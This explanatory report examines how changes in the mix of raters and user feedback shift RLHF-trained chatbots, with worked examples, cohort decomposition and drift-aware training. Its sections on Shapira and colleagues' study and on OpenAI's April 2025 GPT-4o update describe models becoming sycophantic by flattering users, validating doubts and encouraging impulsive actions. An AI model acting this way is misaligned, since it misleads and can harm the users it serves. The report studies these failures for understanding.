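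Companies can also use a reward model without training the chat model further, by having the chat model write several answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. This too can turn a small gap in scores into a large change in what users see. Suppose each answer is equally likely to be warm or plain, and warm answers always score slightly higher. With four candidates, the user sees a warm answer 94% of the time. If warm answers always score slightly lower, that falls to 6%.

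### When the model changes less

The size of the effect depends heavily on τ. Xiao and colleagues ran experiments with values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. At 0.5, the warm answer in the example would go from 40% to 69%, which is still a larger change than the one among raters but much smaller than the change at 0.1.

The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave the warm answer only 1% of the time, training on the later data would raise that to 37%, not 98%. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small language models and found that the models often assigned nearly all the probability to one answer in a pair, perhaps because the answers differed in length. For such pairs, the starting model can affect the result more than a moderate change of raters does.

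A change of raters also has little effect on the model when both groups strongly prefer the same answer. If 90% of early users and 95% of later users preferred the warm answer, a model trained on either group's ratings would give it almost every time. The change is more of a concern for pairs of answers that divide raters almost evenly, which probably include many questions of tone and style.

The formula describes perfect training on a single pair of answers. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply the same algebra to a different problem, in which stressful working conditions shift raters' judgements. In one of their invented cases, a pooled preference moves from 50% to 53%, which widens the reward gap by 0.12 and would roughly triple the odds at τ = 0.1. They caution that the real change depends on the model's capacity, the training method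 and how the reward varies across all possible answers.

Some experimental evidence supports the direction of the effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied models that agree with a user's false belief. They added mistaken beliefs to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

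The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Their theory implies that behaviour changes most when the starting model is unsure whether to agree with the user, and hardly at all when it almost always or almost never does.

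Developers could make models less sensitive to small shifts by changing the penalty. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a term that rewards variety. In theory, the model then gives each answer about as often as the reward model's preferences imply, so a 15-point change in raters' preferences would change how often the model gives an answer by 15 points. In their main tests, this reduced the mismatch by 29% for one small model and 41% for the other. But with τ at 0.1, it made one model's answers up to nearly twice as long. A company also may not want a chatbot whose tone varies at random.

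### What one score does with several groups

Real reward models score many possible answers to a question, and different groups may rank those answers in different orders. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model then ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count:

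Borda score of an answer = its average chance of beating each of the other answers

The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair of answers equally often. The Borda score is the pooled preference when there are two answers, but it can give strange results when there are three.

Suppose early users like a plain answer best, then a warm one, then a gushing one. Later users like the warm answer best, then the gushing one, then the plain one. The scores depend on the mix as follows:

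| Answer | Early users supply 70% of judgements | Early users supply 60% of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 60% |
| Warm | 65% | 70% |
| Gushing | 15% | 20% |

When early users supply 60% of the judgements, most raters still prefer the plain answer to each of the others, yet the warm answer has the highest score because it wins every comparison with the gushing answer. The warm answer overtakes the plain one when early users' share falls below two thirds, but if the gushing answer weren't in the data, this wouldn't happen until their share fell below half. The share of newcomers needed to change the model therefore depends partly on which other answers the company asks people to judge.

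Raters can also exploit this rule. If the early users in the 60% case pretended to like the gushing answer more than the warm one, the warm answer's score would fall to 40% and the plain answer would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues list this incentive to misreport as a weakness of training on human preferences. An organised group might act on it, though someone who only occasionally rates an answer has little reason to.

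A choice between two answers also doesn't show how much the choice matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises mostly high-income students on university admissions. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the answers for the majority but badly harms the students who need the grant. The researchers proved that no method can reliably recover the average benefit to users from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

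The researchers also tested what happens when a reward model learns from two conflicting standards. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Standard used by the raters | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
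|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |

Changing the mix of standards changed the reward model a great deal. But these raters were following different instructions, and ordinary users who follow their own tastes probably differ less from one another. The experiment also measured only the reward models, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained with them.

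The mix of raters can matter even when all groups agree on which answer is better. Liu and colleagues describe models in which some raters choose more consistently than others. Suppose 80% of early users choose the better of two answers, but only 60% of later users do, because they choose more at random. If the mix of early to later users shifts from 80/20 to 20/80, the reward gap between the answers halves, from 1.15 to 0.58. On its own, this would barely change the model, which would give the better answer nearly every time in both cases. It could matter if the company combines this reward with others that favour a different answer.

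### Models trained on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' judgements. They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five AI answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale, which produced 27,375 ratings.

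All the prompts concerned gender, and many came from collections designed to expose harmful behaviour. The researchers generated the answers with a model that had no safety filtering, sometimes instructing it to respond as someone who believes in patriarchy. Everyone rated answers drawn at random from the same pool, so choice of topics can't explain the differences between the groups.

| Group | Compared with | Difference in ratings |
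|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity 18% lower, stereotypical bias 20.9% lower |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity 27.9% higher, emotional awareness 27% higher |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity 58% higher, emotional awareness 44% higher |
| People aged 51–60 | People aged 18–30 | Helpfulness 40.6% lower |

These percentages may make the differences look larger than they are. They come from a type of regression that normally estimates the odds of giving a higher rating, and a 27% change in odds can correspond to a small change in the average score.

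People in the same group often disagreed as well, so no group had a single standard for a model to learn. Agreement on toxicity within groups ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven language models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings per group. They used direct preference optimisation, which doesn't need a separate reward model. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, and its scores matched human experts' judgements 85% of the time.

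Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by about 5.0 percentage points. Training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by about 4.7 points. Training on women's ratings instead of men's reduced toxicity by about 3.4 points. These are averages across the seven models. The effects were specific to the quality people had rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness.

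Two of these results are surprising, because Conservative and Black participants had rated the answers as more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on that quality. Perhaps people who give high ratings more freely also reward answers that stricter raters would mark down. GPT-4o-mini's scores may also reflect a view of emotional awareness closer to that of liberal and White participants, in which case a lower score doesn't mean the model served the other groups worse.

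The study is the best direct evidence in this report that who rates the answers can change how a model behaves. It doesn't show what happens when users change gradually, because each model learned from only one group, which is like replacing every rater at once. If the effect grew in proportion to a group's share of the ratings, a 32-point rise in women's share would reduce toxicity by only about 1.1 points. That assumption is rough, because a model can change abruptly when raters are almost evenly split.

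These effects are also much smaller than the one in the worked example, because the example follows a single pair of answers on which the majority preference changes. Ali and colleagues averaged results over many prompts, and the groups may well have favoured the same answer on most of them.

Technical choices had larger effects than the choice of raters:

| Choice | Option | Reduction in toxicity |
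|---|---|---|
| Handling disagreement | Keep every rating | 24.2 points |
| | Average the ratings | 22.9 points |
| | Use the majority's rating | 15.8 points |
| | Use one rater at random | 14.6 points |
| | Keep only unanimous ratings | 3.9 points |
| Rating scale | Five points | 24.2 points |
| | Three points | 22.5 points |
| | Two points | 19.8 points |
| Training method, for toxicity and emotional awareness together | Direct preference optimisation | 15.9 points |
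| | Group relative policy optimisation | 2.0 points |

Keeping every rating instead of only the majority rating made a difference of 8.4 points, more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Extra training examples don't seem to explain most of this difference, because averaging also leaves only one rating per answer and did almost as well as keeping them all. Majority voting seems to discard useful information about how divided people are.

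If a company changes its rating scale or how it handles disagreement while its users are also changing, the model could therefore shift a lot for reasons that have little to do with the users.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of user feedback contributing to a problem in a deployed chatbot. According to OpenAI, the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

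The company released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, new uses of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

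An extra reward can make flattering answers more likely even when the combined reward still favours honest ones. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 below an honest one, while the reward from user feedback scores it 0.4 above. With τ = 0.1, the main reward alone would multiply the flattering answer's odds by 0.05. If the company gives user feedback a weight of 20%, the combined gap is 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.4 = −0.16, and the factor becomes 0.20. The flattering answer's odds are then four times what they would be under the main reward alone. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account does not include the weights it used.

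OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

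The A/B test was a poor check on this problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. If users tend to click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained partly on those ratings will do well in a test that counts them. The expert testers were more useful here because they judged the model by a different standard.

OpenAI said that the growing use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, but it did not blame a change in who was using ChatGPT. More conversations of this kind could have put more approval of comforting answers into the thumbs data, and could also have made the same amount of flattery more harmful. OpenAI's account doesn't establish either effect. Researchers could test the first by training the same model on thumbs data from a year earlier and comparing the results.

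Even with a stable user base, though, the update changed whose judgements counted, because a new reward from thumbs data gives ordinary users more influence over training relative to whoever or whatever supplies the main reward. Unlike many paid raters, these users judge replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this makes rewards more sycophantic, because people who share the mistaken belief in a question are more likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it. If they are right, moving from paid raters to users could make a model more sycophantic even if the two groups had identical tastes.

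After the update, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and, in some cases, let volunteers try new models early.

### The protests over GPT-4o's withdrawal

Some users did not want a less agreeable chatbot. Supporters of GPT-4o were still campaigning for it eight months after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, held an online question-and-answer session, they filled it with complaints that newer models had become less intelligent and requests to bring GPT-4o back. In October, one long-standing supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers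 that would let other people run it. He praised its ability to follow jokes and tone.

Users have also grown attached to older models other than GPT-4o. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that when OpenAI announced a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, fans complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior. Some of this may be a dislike of change. The GPT-4o campaign also isn't evidence that users wanted the April 2025 update, which OpenAI had withdrawn long before.

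The protesters' share of ChatGPT's users is unclear. ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users, so even a million protesters would be only about 0.1% of them. Their visibility online therefore doesn't show what most users prefer.

A group that small could still matter in the thumbs data if its members were active enough. If 0.1% of users each sent ten times as many messages as other users and rated ten times as large a share of the answers, they would supply about 9% of the ratings. If 95% of their ratings favoured a warm answer and everyone else were evenly split, the pooled preference for the warm answer would be 54%. At τ = 0.1, with a neutral starting model, the trained model would give the warm answer 84% of the time. There is no evidence that GPT-4o's supporters rate answers this often.

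Withdrawing a model can also change who the raters are. If people who loved GPT-4o stop using ChatGPT, later preference data will contain fewer of their judgements, and the next model may suit them even less. A release that attracts people who like a warmer style could have the opposite effect. Changes in the raters and changes in the model can reinforce each other, which makes it harder to tell which came first.

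### User feedback in training since then

Of the two systems disclosed in 2026 and described earlier, Cursor's coding tool is more exposed to a change of users than Meta's role-playing chatbots. The tool's rewards come from users' interactions, and Cursor has little time between versions to notice that the mix of users has changed. A change in who clicks would affect Meta's chatbots only indirectly, because predicted thumbs-ups are not their main reward.

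OpenAI's and Anthropic's data policies don't show how much thumbs feedback influences a model. To apply the worked example to a real chatbot, an outsider would need to know how each group judges the same answers, how much of the feedback each group supplies, and how heavily the company weights the resulting reward against its other rewards and the penalty τ. No company appears to have published all of these for one product.

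## How can a change of users be told apart from a change of minds?

A company that records which group each rater belongs to can calculate how much of a change in average approval came from new users and how much from changed judgements. The calculation uses each group's share of the feedback and its average approval at each date. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the method in 1955. Economists often call it the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, after Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who introduced similar methods to economics in 1973.

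composition effect = sum over groups of (change in share) × (mean of approval before and after)

within-group change = sum over groups of (change in approval) × (mean of share before and after)

The two parts always add up to the change in the average. Suppose early users supply 80% of the feedback at first and 30% later, while both they and the later users become slightly more approving:

| Group | Share of feedback | Approval | Composition effect | Within-group change |
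|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early users | 80% → 30% | 70% → 72% | −0.5 × 71 = −35.5 | 0.55 × 2 = +1.1 |
| Later users | 20% → 70% | 50% → 53% | +0.5 × 51.5 = +25.75 | 0.45 × 3 = +1.35 |
| Everyone | 100% | 66% → 58.7% | −9.75 | +2.45 |

Average approval falls by 7.3 percentage points, although both groups approve of more answers than before. If "approval" means choosing answer A over answer B, a reward model trained on the later data would favour A by 0.35 instead of 0.66, even though both groups had come to like A more.

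Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018) proved in *Can you Trust the Trend?* that it requires the mix of groups to change and the groups to have different averages. The effect of the changing mix must also be larger than the change within groups. In this example a small shift in the mix is enough, since the average starts to fall once later users' share rises from 20% to about 32%.

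Taking the mean of the before and after figures is only a convention. If the company used the earlier approval figures and the later shares, it would get −10 and +2.7. Using the later approval figures and the earlier shares would give −9.5 and +2.2. The differences are small here but grow when shares and approval both change a lot.

How the company divides users into groups can matter much more. Suppose the later users are students, who approve of 60% of answers, and retired people, who approve of 40%. If students' share of the later users' feedback rises from 50% to 65%, the later users' approval rises from 50% to 53% without anyone changing their mind. A company that treats the later users as one group could mistake this rise for a change of minds. It can test for this by dividing its users into smaller groups, but very small groups have too few judgements to give reliable averages.

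### Shorter comments on Reddit

In *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2015), Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. They analysed 1.17 billion Reddit comments posted between October 2007 and December 2014, and grouped users by the year of their first post. The lengths below are presumably in characters.

| Year of first post | Average comment length that year | Average comment length in 2014 |
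|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 220 | 246 |
| 2008 | 198 | 229 |
| 2009 | 201 | 217 |
| 2010 | 184 | 204 |
| 2011 | 167 | 183 |
| 2012 | 167 | 172 |
| 2013 | 164 | 165 |
| All users | 220 (in 2007) | 176 |

The average comment became 20% shorter over the period, even though every cohort in the table ended up writing longer comments than in its first year. Later cohorts generally wrote shorter comments and were far larger. A manager who saw only the overall average might have wrongly concluded that existing users were writing less and tried to persuade them to write more.

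The pattern had some exceptions. The 2007 and 2009 cohorts wrote shorter comments in their second year than in their first, and people who joined in 2014 wrote longer comments that year than the 2012 and 2013 cohorts did.

Kitagawa's formula also can't handle a completely new group, because it has no earlier average. A simple alternative is:

change in average = (existing users' new average − old average) + newcomers' share × (newcomers' average − existing users' new average)

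The average Reddit comment shrank from 220 characters in 2007 to 204 in 2008. Existing users averaged 208 in 2008 and newcomers 198, so newcomers must have written about 40% of the comments. Existing users account for 12 of the 16 characters lost, and newcomers for 4. But the 2007 figure covers only three months. Between 2008 and 2014, by contrast, users who joined after 2008 account for more than the whole fall, because the 2007 and 2008 cohorts were both writing longer comments by 2014.

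### When existing users change

New users do not explain every trend in a growing product. Chatterji and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the growth in non-work messages on ChatGPT happened within cohorts. If that fraction also applies to the 20-point rise in the share of non-work messages, changes within cohorts account for more than 13 points and the arrival of new cohorts for fewer than 7. The non-work share of people's messages grew the longer they stayed on ChatGPT.

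This finding is about what people use ChatGPT for, not which answers they prefer. Still, newcomers explain only a small part of the change, though they would have been an obvious explanation because ChatGPT's users were changing quickly over the same period.

Newcomers caused most of the change on Bing Copilot, and the overall trend there sometimes went in the opposite direction from individual users' trends. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the average number of user messages per conversation rose about 1.5-fold between April and September 2024, but people who used Copilot on 11 to 25 days sent fewer messages per conversation over time.

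The researchers checked this explanation by looking at people who used Copilot on only one to four days, and so had little time to change their habits. Those who started later in the period already behaved like the later population. A company could run a similar check on its preference data by comparing the first few judgements of people who joined at different times. The answers they judged should be comparable, though, because a better model could otherwise make later joiners look easier to please.

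### A change within a cohort may not be a change of mind

A cohort's average can change because some of its members leave. Suppose 70 of the 100 people who joined in a given month approve of 80% of answers, while the other 30 approve of only 40%. If everyone gives the same amount of feedback, average approval is 68%. If 20 of the less satisfied users leave, the average rises to 75%. The decomposition would count this as a within-group change, even though no one's judgments changed.

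Barbosa and colleagues found that the number of posts per active Reddit user rose with time since joining, which made it look as if people posted more as they gained experience. When they divided each cohort by how long its members stayed, they found that people who left early had posted less from the start, so the average rose as they left.

However, departures do not explain the longer comments. Comments grew longer both among people who left early and among those who stayed. People who wrote longer comments were also more likely to leave, which should have lowered the cohort's average length.

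*Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) describes a test for trends that come from the mix of people in the data. The researcher shuffles the data to break any link between the outcome and the variable of interest, then checks whether the trend remains. In one example, online shoppers seemed to spend more on an item the longer they had waited since their last purchase. The trend remained after Lerman shuffled the prices, because frequent buyers bought cheaper items and made most of the purchases that followed a short wait. Among people who made exactly five purchases, the trend appeared in the real data but not in the shuffled data, which suggests that shoppers did spend more after longer waits.

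A company could adapt the test by shuffling each group's judgements between two dates while keeping the number from each group at each date the same. In the opening example, if the company collected equal amounts of feedback at both dates, average approval would still fall by 9.1 points after shuffling. Since shuffling removes any difference between a group's earlier and later judgements, that fall must come from the change in the mix of groups. Like the decomposition, the test can't detect changes in the mix inside a group.

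People can also change their requests when a new model arrives. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examines about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users. People usually settled into a way of phrasing requests within a handful of conversations, but those who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began experimenting again. These users chose when to switch, and the researchers caution that the data can't establish cause and effect. If a new model does change how people phrase requests, a cohort's ratings before and after a release cover different requests as well as different answers.

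A change in a group's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may mean that its members changed their minds, or only that different members are clicking. The same change is stronger evidence of changed minds if it occurs among people whom the company has asked to judge every answer.

### Experience, calendar time and joining date

It is also hard to tell why cohorts differ. People might judge answers differently because they have more experience with the product, because something has changed for everyone, or because different kinds of people joined at different times. Demographers call these age, period and cohort effects. For a chatbot, "age" means time since joining, not the user's age in years.

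The three effects are hard to separate because time since joining always equals the current date minus the joining date. Suppose a company records the following approval rates:

| Joined in | Approval in 2024 | Approval in 2025 | Approval in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 60% | 63% | 66% |
| 2025 | – | 61% | 64% |
| 2026 | – | – | 62% |

At least three explanations fit these figures exactly:

| Explanation | Effect of each year of experience | Effect of each calendar year | Effect of joining a year later |
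|---|---|---|---|
| Experience makes people more approving, and newcomers are more generous | +3 points | 0 | +1 point |
| Experience and calendar time both raise approval | +2 points | +1 point | 0 |
| Everyone becomes more approving each year, and newcomers are harsher | 0 | +3 points | −2 points |

Newcomers are more generous under one explanation and harsher under another. More feedback of the same kind would not show which is right, because every prediction stays the same if any amount is added to the effects of experience and joining date and subtracted from the effect of calendar date.

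The choice of explanation matters if the trends don't continue. If experience stops making people more approving after a few years, the 2026 cohort will eventually catch up with the 2024 cohort under the first explanation but remain 4 points lower under the third.

Only steady trends are impossible to separate in this way. If approval jumped in every cohort on the day of a new release, calendar time would explain the jump much better than experience would. A company can also assume something about one of the effects, such as that experience stops mattering after the first year, but its conclusions are then only as good as that assumption.

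Data from a single period is even less informative. In one week of Claude conversations from February 2026, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a conversation that Claude judged successful. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared conversations on the same tasks, and about 4 when it also accounted for the model, type of use and country.

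Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better, but acknowledges that early adopters may have been different from the start and that people who left are missing from the data. Everyone in the sample used Claude in the same week, so those who had used it longer had also joined earlier. Adjusting for the task or country can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of joining early.

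Kitagawa's decomposition works despite this problem. A company can measure how much the average changed because newer cohorts supplied more of the feedback, even if it doesn't know why those cohorts judge differently.

### Asking people to judge the same answers again

A company can avoid some of these problems by saving a few hundred requests, each with two answers, and asking people to compare them at regular intervals. A new model or a change in what people ask for can't directly affect the results, because the requests and answers stay the same. The company also needs to control who does the judging:

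| Who judges | What they judge | Possible causes of a change |
|---|---|---|
| The same people | The same answers | Changed minds, practice, memory or fatigue |
| A new sample of users | The same answers | Changed minds or changed users |
| The same people | New answers | Changed minds, practice, requests or model |
| A new sample of users | New answers | Changed minds, users, requests or model |

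Ordinary thumbs data resemble the last row, with the added problem that people choose whether to respond.

Surveying the same people again alongside a new sample can separate changed users from changed minds. In the opening example, suppose the company sets up a panel with the original 80/20 mix of early and later users. If everyone stays in the panel, its preference for answer A rises from 66% to 68.2%, while a new sample with the later 30/70 mix gives 58.7%. The panel's 2.2-point rise is due to changed minds, and the 9.5-point drop from the panel to the new sample is due to changed users. These figures match the version of the decomposition that uses the earlier shares.

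A panel can also detect a small change with fewer people. If choices were split almost evenly and each person made one, a company would need two separate samples of about 5,000 people each to measure the change with a standard error of 1 percentage point. If the same people chose both times and their answers had a correlation of 0.6, about 2,000 people would be enough. Less consistent raters would reduce this advantage.

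Panels have their own problems. Some members leave, and those who stay may remember their earlier choices or become unusually practised at judging answers. A fixed panel also contains no newcomers, so the company could add a group of new users in each round and compare them with long-standing users on the same answers at the same time.

The saved answers also become dated. A reply that impressed people in 2024 may seem poor to someone used to a newer model. That is a real change in standards, which the company may want to measure. But old requests can also become less typical of what people ask. Replacing some requests each round, while keeping enough to compare with the previous round, would reduce this problem.

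Even a good panel may not predict thumbs data exactly, because its members judge answers to other people's requests.

A cheaper option is to store with each judgement the month the rater joined, the model version, the kind of request and the design of the feedback screen. The joining month is enough to decompose a change by cohort, but the company also needs a code that links judgements from the same person to find out whether a cohort changed because some members left.

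That code should identify people reliably. Hicke and Tomlinson used anonymous IDs based on account logins and cookies, and published only averages over more than 200 users. With WildChat they had to rely on scrambled IP addresses, which can make several people on a shared network look like one user, or one person with several devices look like several users.

### Giving old judgements less weight

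Another response to drift is to train mainly on recent data. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, developed a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that does this. They call it non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO. It assumes that the reward for an answer can change over time:

P(A beats B at time t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

The goal is to match preferences at the current time, T. NS-DPO treats every comparison as evidence about current preferences, but reduces the penalty for getting an older one wrong:

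penalty for one comparison = −γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(h)

Here h measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one:

h = τ × [log(new probability of chosen / old probability of chosen) − log(new probability of rejected / old probability of rejected)]

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller value makes older comparisons lose weight faster. The newest comparisons keep their full weight. With γ = 0.95, which the researchers used in several tests, a comparison loses half its weight about every 13.5 time steps. In a dataset covering 100 steps, the oldest comparisons count for about 0.6% as much as the newest. If γ is 1, NS-DPO becomes ordinary DPO.

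For a simplified type of model, Son and colleagues also derived an upper bound on how much worse the trained model can be than the best possible one. The bound assumes a known limit on how much preferences change in total, and more change calls for faster forgetting. It shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The bound for standard methods, which assume fixed preferences, shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so halving it takes only four times as much.

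The researchers then tested NS-DPO on a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, they used survey answers from different countries to gradually shift the training preferences from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that gave all the data equal weight. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped ordinary DPO.

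In other experiments, one reward model labelled the older comparisons and another labelled the newer ones. NS-DPO's advantage was up to 20 percentage points when the two models' labels often differed and the switch between models came late. When preferences didn't change, NS-DPO performed about as well as ordinary DPO.

These results are good evidence that discounting helps when old preferences no longer matter. They don't show that discounting is the right response to a change of users, although Son and colleagues mention changing demographics as one cause of drift. Halfway through the survey experiment, the preferences could represent either Americans who have moved halfway towards German opinion or a population that is half American and half German, and the training data would be the same. But the researchers tested the model only on the final, German preferences, so forgetting what Americans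 preferred could only help its score.

Forgetting American users' old preferences would be right if they had changed their minds, but a mistake if they still held those preferences and still used the product.

To see the difference, suppose a company has 100 equally large batches of comparisons between answers A and B, and something changes after the fiftieth. With γ = 0.95, the second half of the data receives about 93% of the total weight. In the second and third cases below, early users choose A 70% of the time and later users choose it 50% of the time. Nobody changes their mind, but early users' share of the feedback falls from 80% to 5%.

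| What happened | Current users who prefer A | Estimate with equal weights | Estimate with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference for A fell from 70% to 50% | 50% | 60% | 51% |
| Early users still make up 30% of users but rarely give feedback | 56% | 58.5% | 52% |
| Most early users left and now make up 5% of users | 51% | 58.5% | 52% |

Discounting works well in the first and third cases but not in the second, where it gives too little weight to people who are still using the product. The second and third cases have the same preference data, so no γ can be right for both, and to choose γ the company needs to know who its current users are.

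Temporary changes create a similar problem. If students use a chatbot less during the holidays, a model trained mainly on recent feedback will give their preferences less weight just before they return.

Discounting older feedback loses information from people whose preferences haven't changed, even when recent feedback has the right mix of users. With γ = 0.95, a discounted average over 100 equal batches has about as much random error as an unweighted average over 39. This is a bigger problem for small groups, which have few judgements to begin with.

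A company that stores joining dates could instead discount each cohort's old judgements at a different rate. It could give them less weight if a panel indicates that the cohort's members have changed their minds, and keep more of the data from cohorts whose preferences have stayed the same.

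## Can the views of users who stay silent be recovered?

As with the ratings of Claude, clicks alone can't show how satisfied silent users are. Imagine three chatbots that each give 1,000 answers and receive the same feedback:

| Answers that satisfy | Satisfied users click | Dissatisfied users click | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4% | 8 | 8 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 8 | 8 |
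| 20% | 4% | 1% | 8 | 8 |

The first chatbot satisfies four times as many users as the third, but nobody could tell them apart from their clicks. Each company has two numbers and three unknowns:

thumbs-up per answer = s × a

thumbs-down per answer = (1 − s) × b

As before, s is the share of answers that satisfy users, and a and b are the feedback rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. We know from the clicks only that at least 8 answers satisfied users and at least 8 did not, so s could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99.2%, depending on a and b.

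### What each correction assumes

Missing judgements are easier to deal with if the chance of a click depends only on things the company records. For example, users might click more often on answers about code than on answers about recipes, but within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users might click equally often. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", even though the chance of a click varies by topic. In the first and third chatbots, the chance depends on the judgement itself, so the data are "missing not at random".

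Inverse-probability weighting divides each judgement by the chance that it was recorded. For the first chatbot, each thumbs-up stands for 100 satisfying answers and each thumbs-down for 25 unsatisfying ones. This gives the correct totals of 800 and 200, but only because the example supplies the click rates. A real company would usually estimate the chance of a click from recorded traits such as topic or country, so a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down on the same topic would get the same weight.

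Post-stratification sorts the answers into strata, takes the average judgement in each, and weights it by the stratum's share of all answers. It assumes that within a stratum, people who click have the same opinions as people who don't. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are about code, of which 60% satisfy, and half are recipes, of which 90% satisfy:

| Who clicks | Average of all clicks | After post-stratification | True satisfaction |
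|---|---|---|---|
| Users click on 4% of code answers and 1% of recipes, whatever they think | 66% | 75% | 75% |
| Satisfied users click on 3% of code answers and 1% of recipes, and dissatisfied users click twice as often | 51% | 62% | 75% |

In the second case, the correction removes only about half of the error.

Pollsters often combine post-stratification with multilevel regression, which helps when some strata have few responses. The regression pulls unreliable averages towards those of similar strata before the weighting. This reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises if dissatisfied users click more often than satisfied ones in every stratum.

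The economist James Heckman published a model in 1979 that allows opinions to affect who responds. One equation predicts whether a judgement is recorded, another predicts the judgement, and the model lets the unexplained parts of the two be correlated. To estimate that correlation credibly, a company needs something that affects whether users give feedback but not how satisfied they are, such as a larger feedback button shown to randomly chosen users.

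Suppose users rate 1% of answers with the standard feedback button, and 50% of those ratings are positive. With a larger button, they rate 2% of answers, and 55% of the ratings are positive. The extra ratings are more positive than the usual ones, so the silent users may be more satisfied too. But the model has to extrapolate from 2% of answers to all of them by assuming a particular statistical distribution, usually the normal distribution, and the company can't check that assumption for the other 98%.

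A newer approach, which *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) develops, uses measurements that an AI model can make of every interaction, rated or not. Such a measurement can serve as a "shadow variable" if it is related to satisfaction but has no further connection with clicking. Suppose an AI model gives a high score to 75% of answers with a thumbs-up and 25% of those with a thumbs-down. If the same percentages hold among silent users, then

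share of all answers with a high score = 0.75 × s + 0.25 × (1 − s)

This share would be 65% for the first chatbot, 50% for the second and 35% for the third, so even a score that is often wrong could tell them apart. But if people click thumbs-up only on exceptionally good answers, those answers will probably score higher than other satisfactory answers, and the estimate will be wrong.

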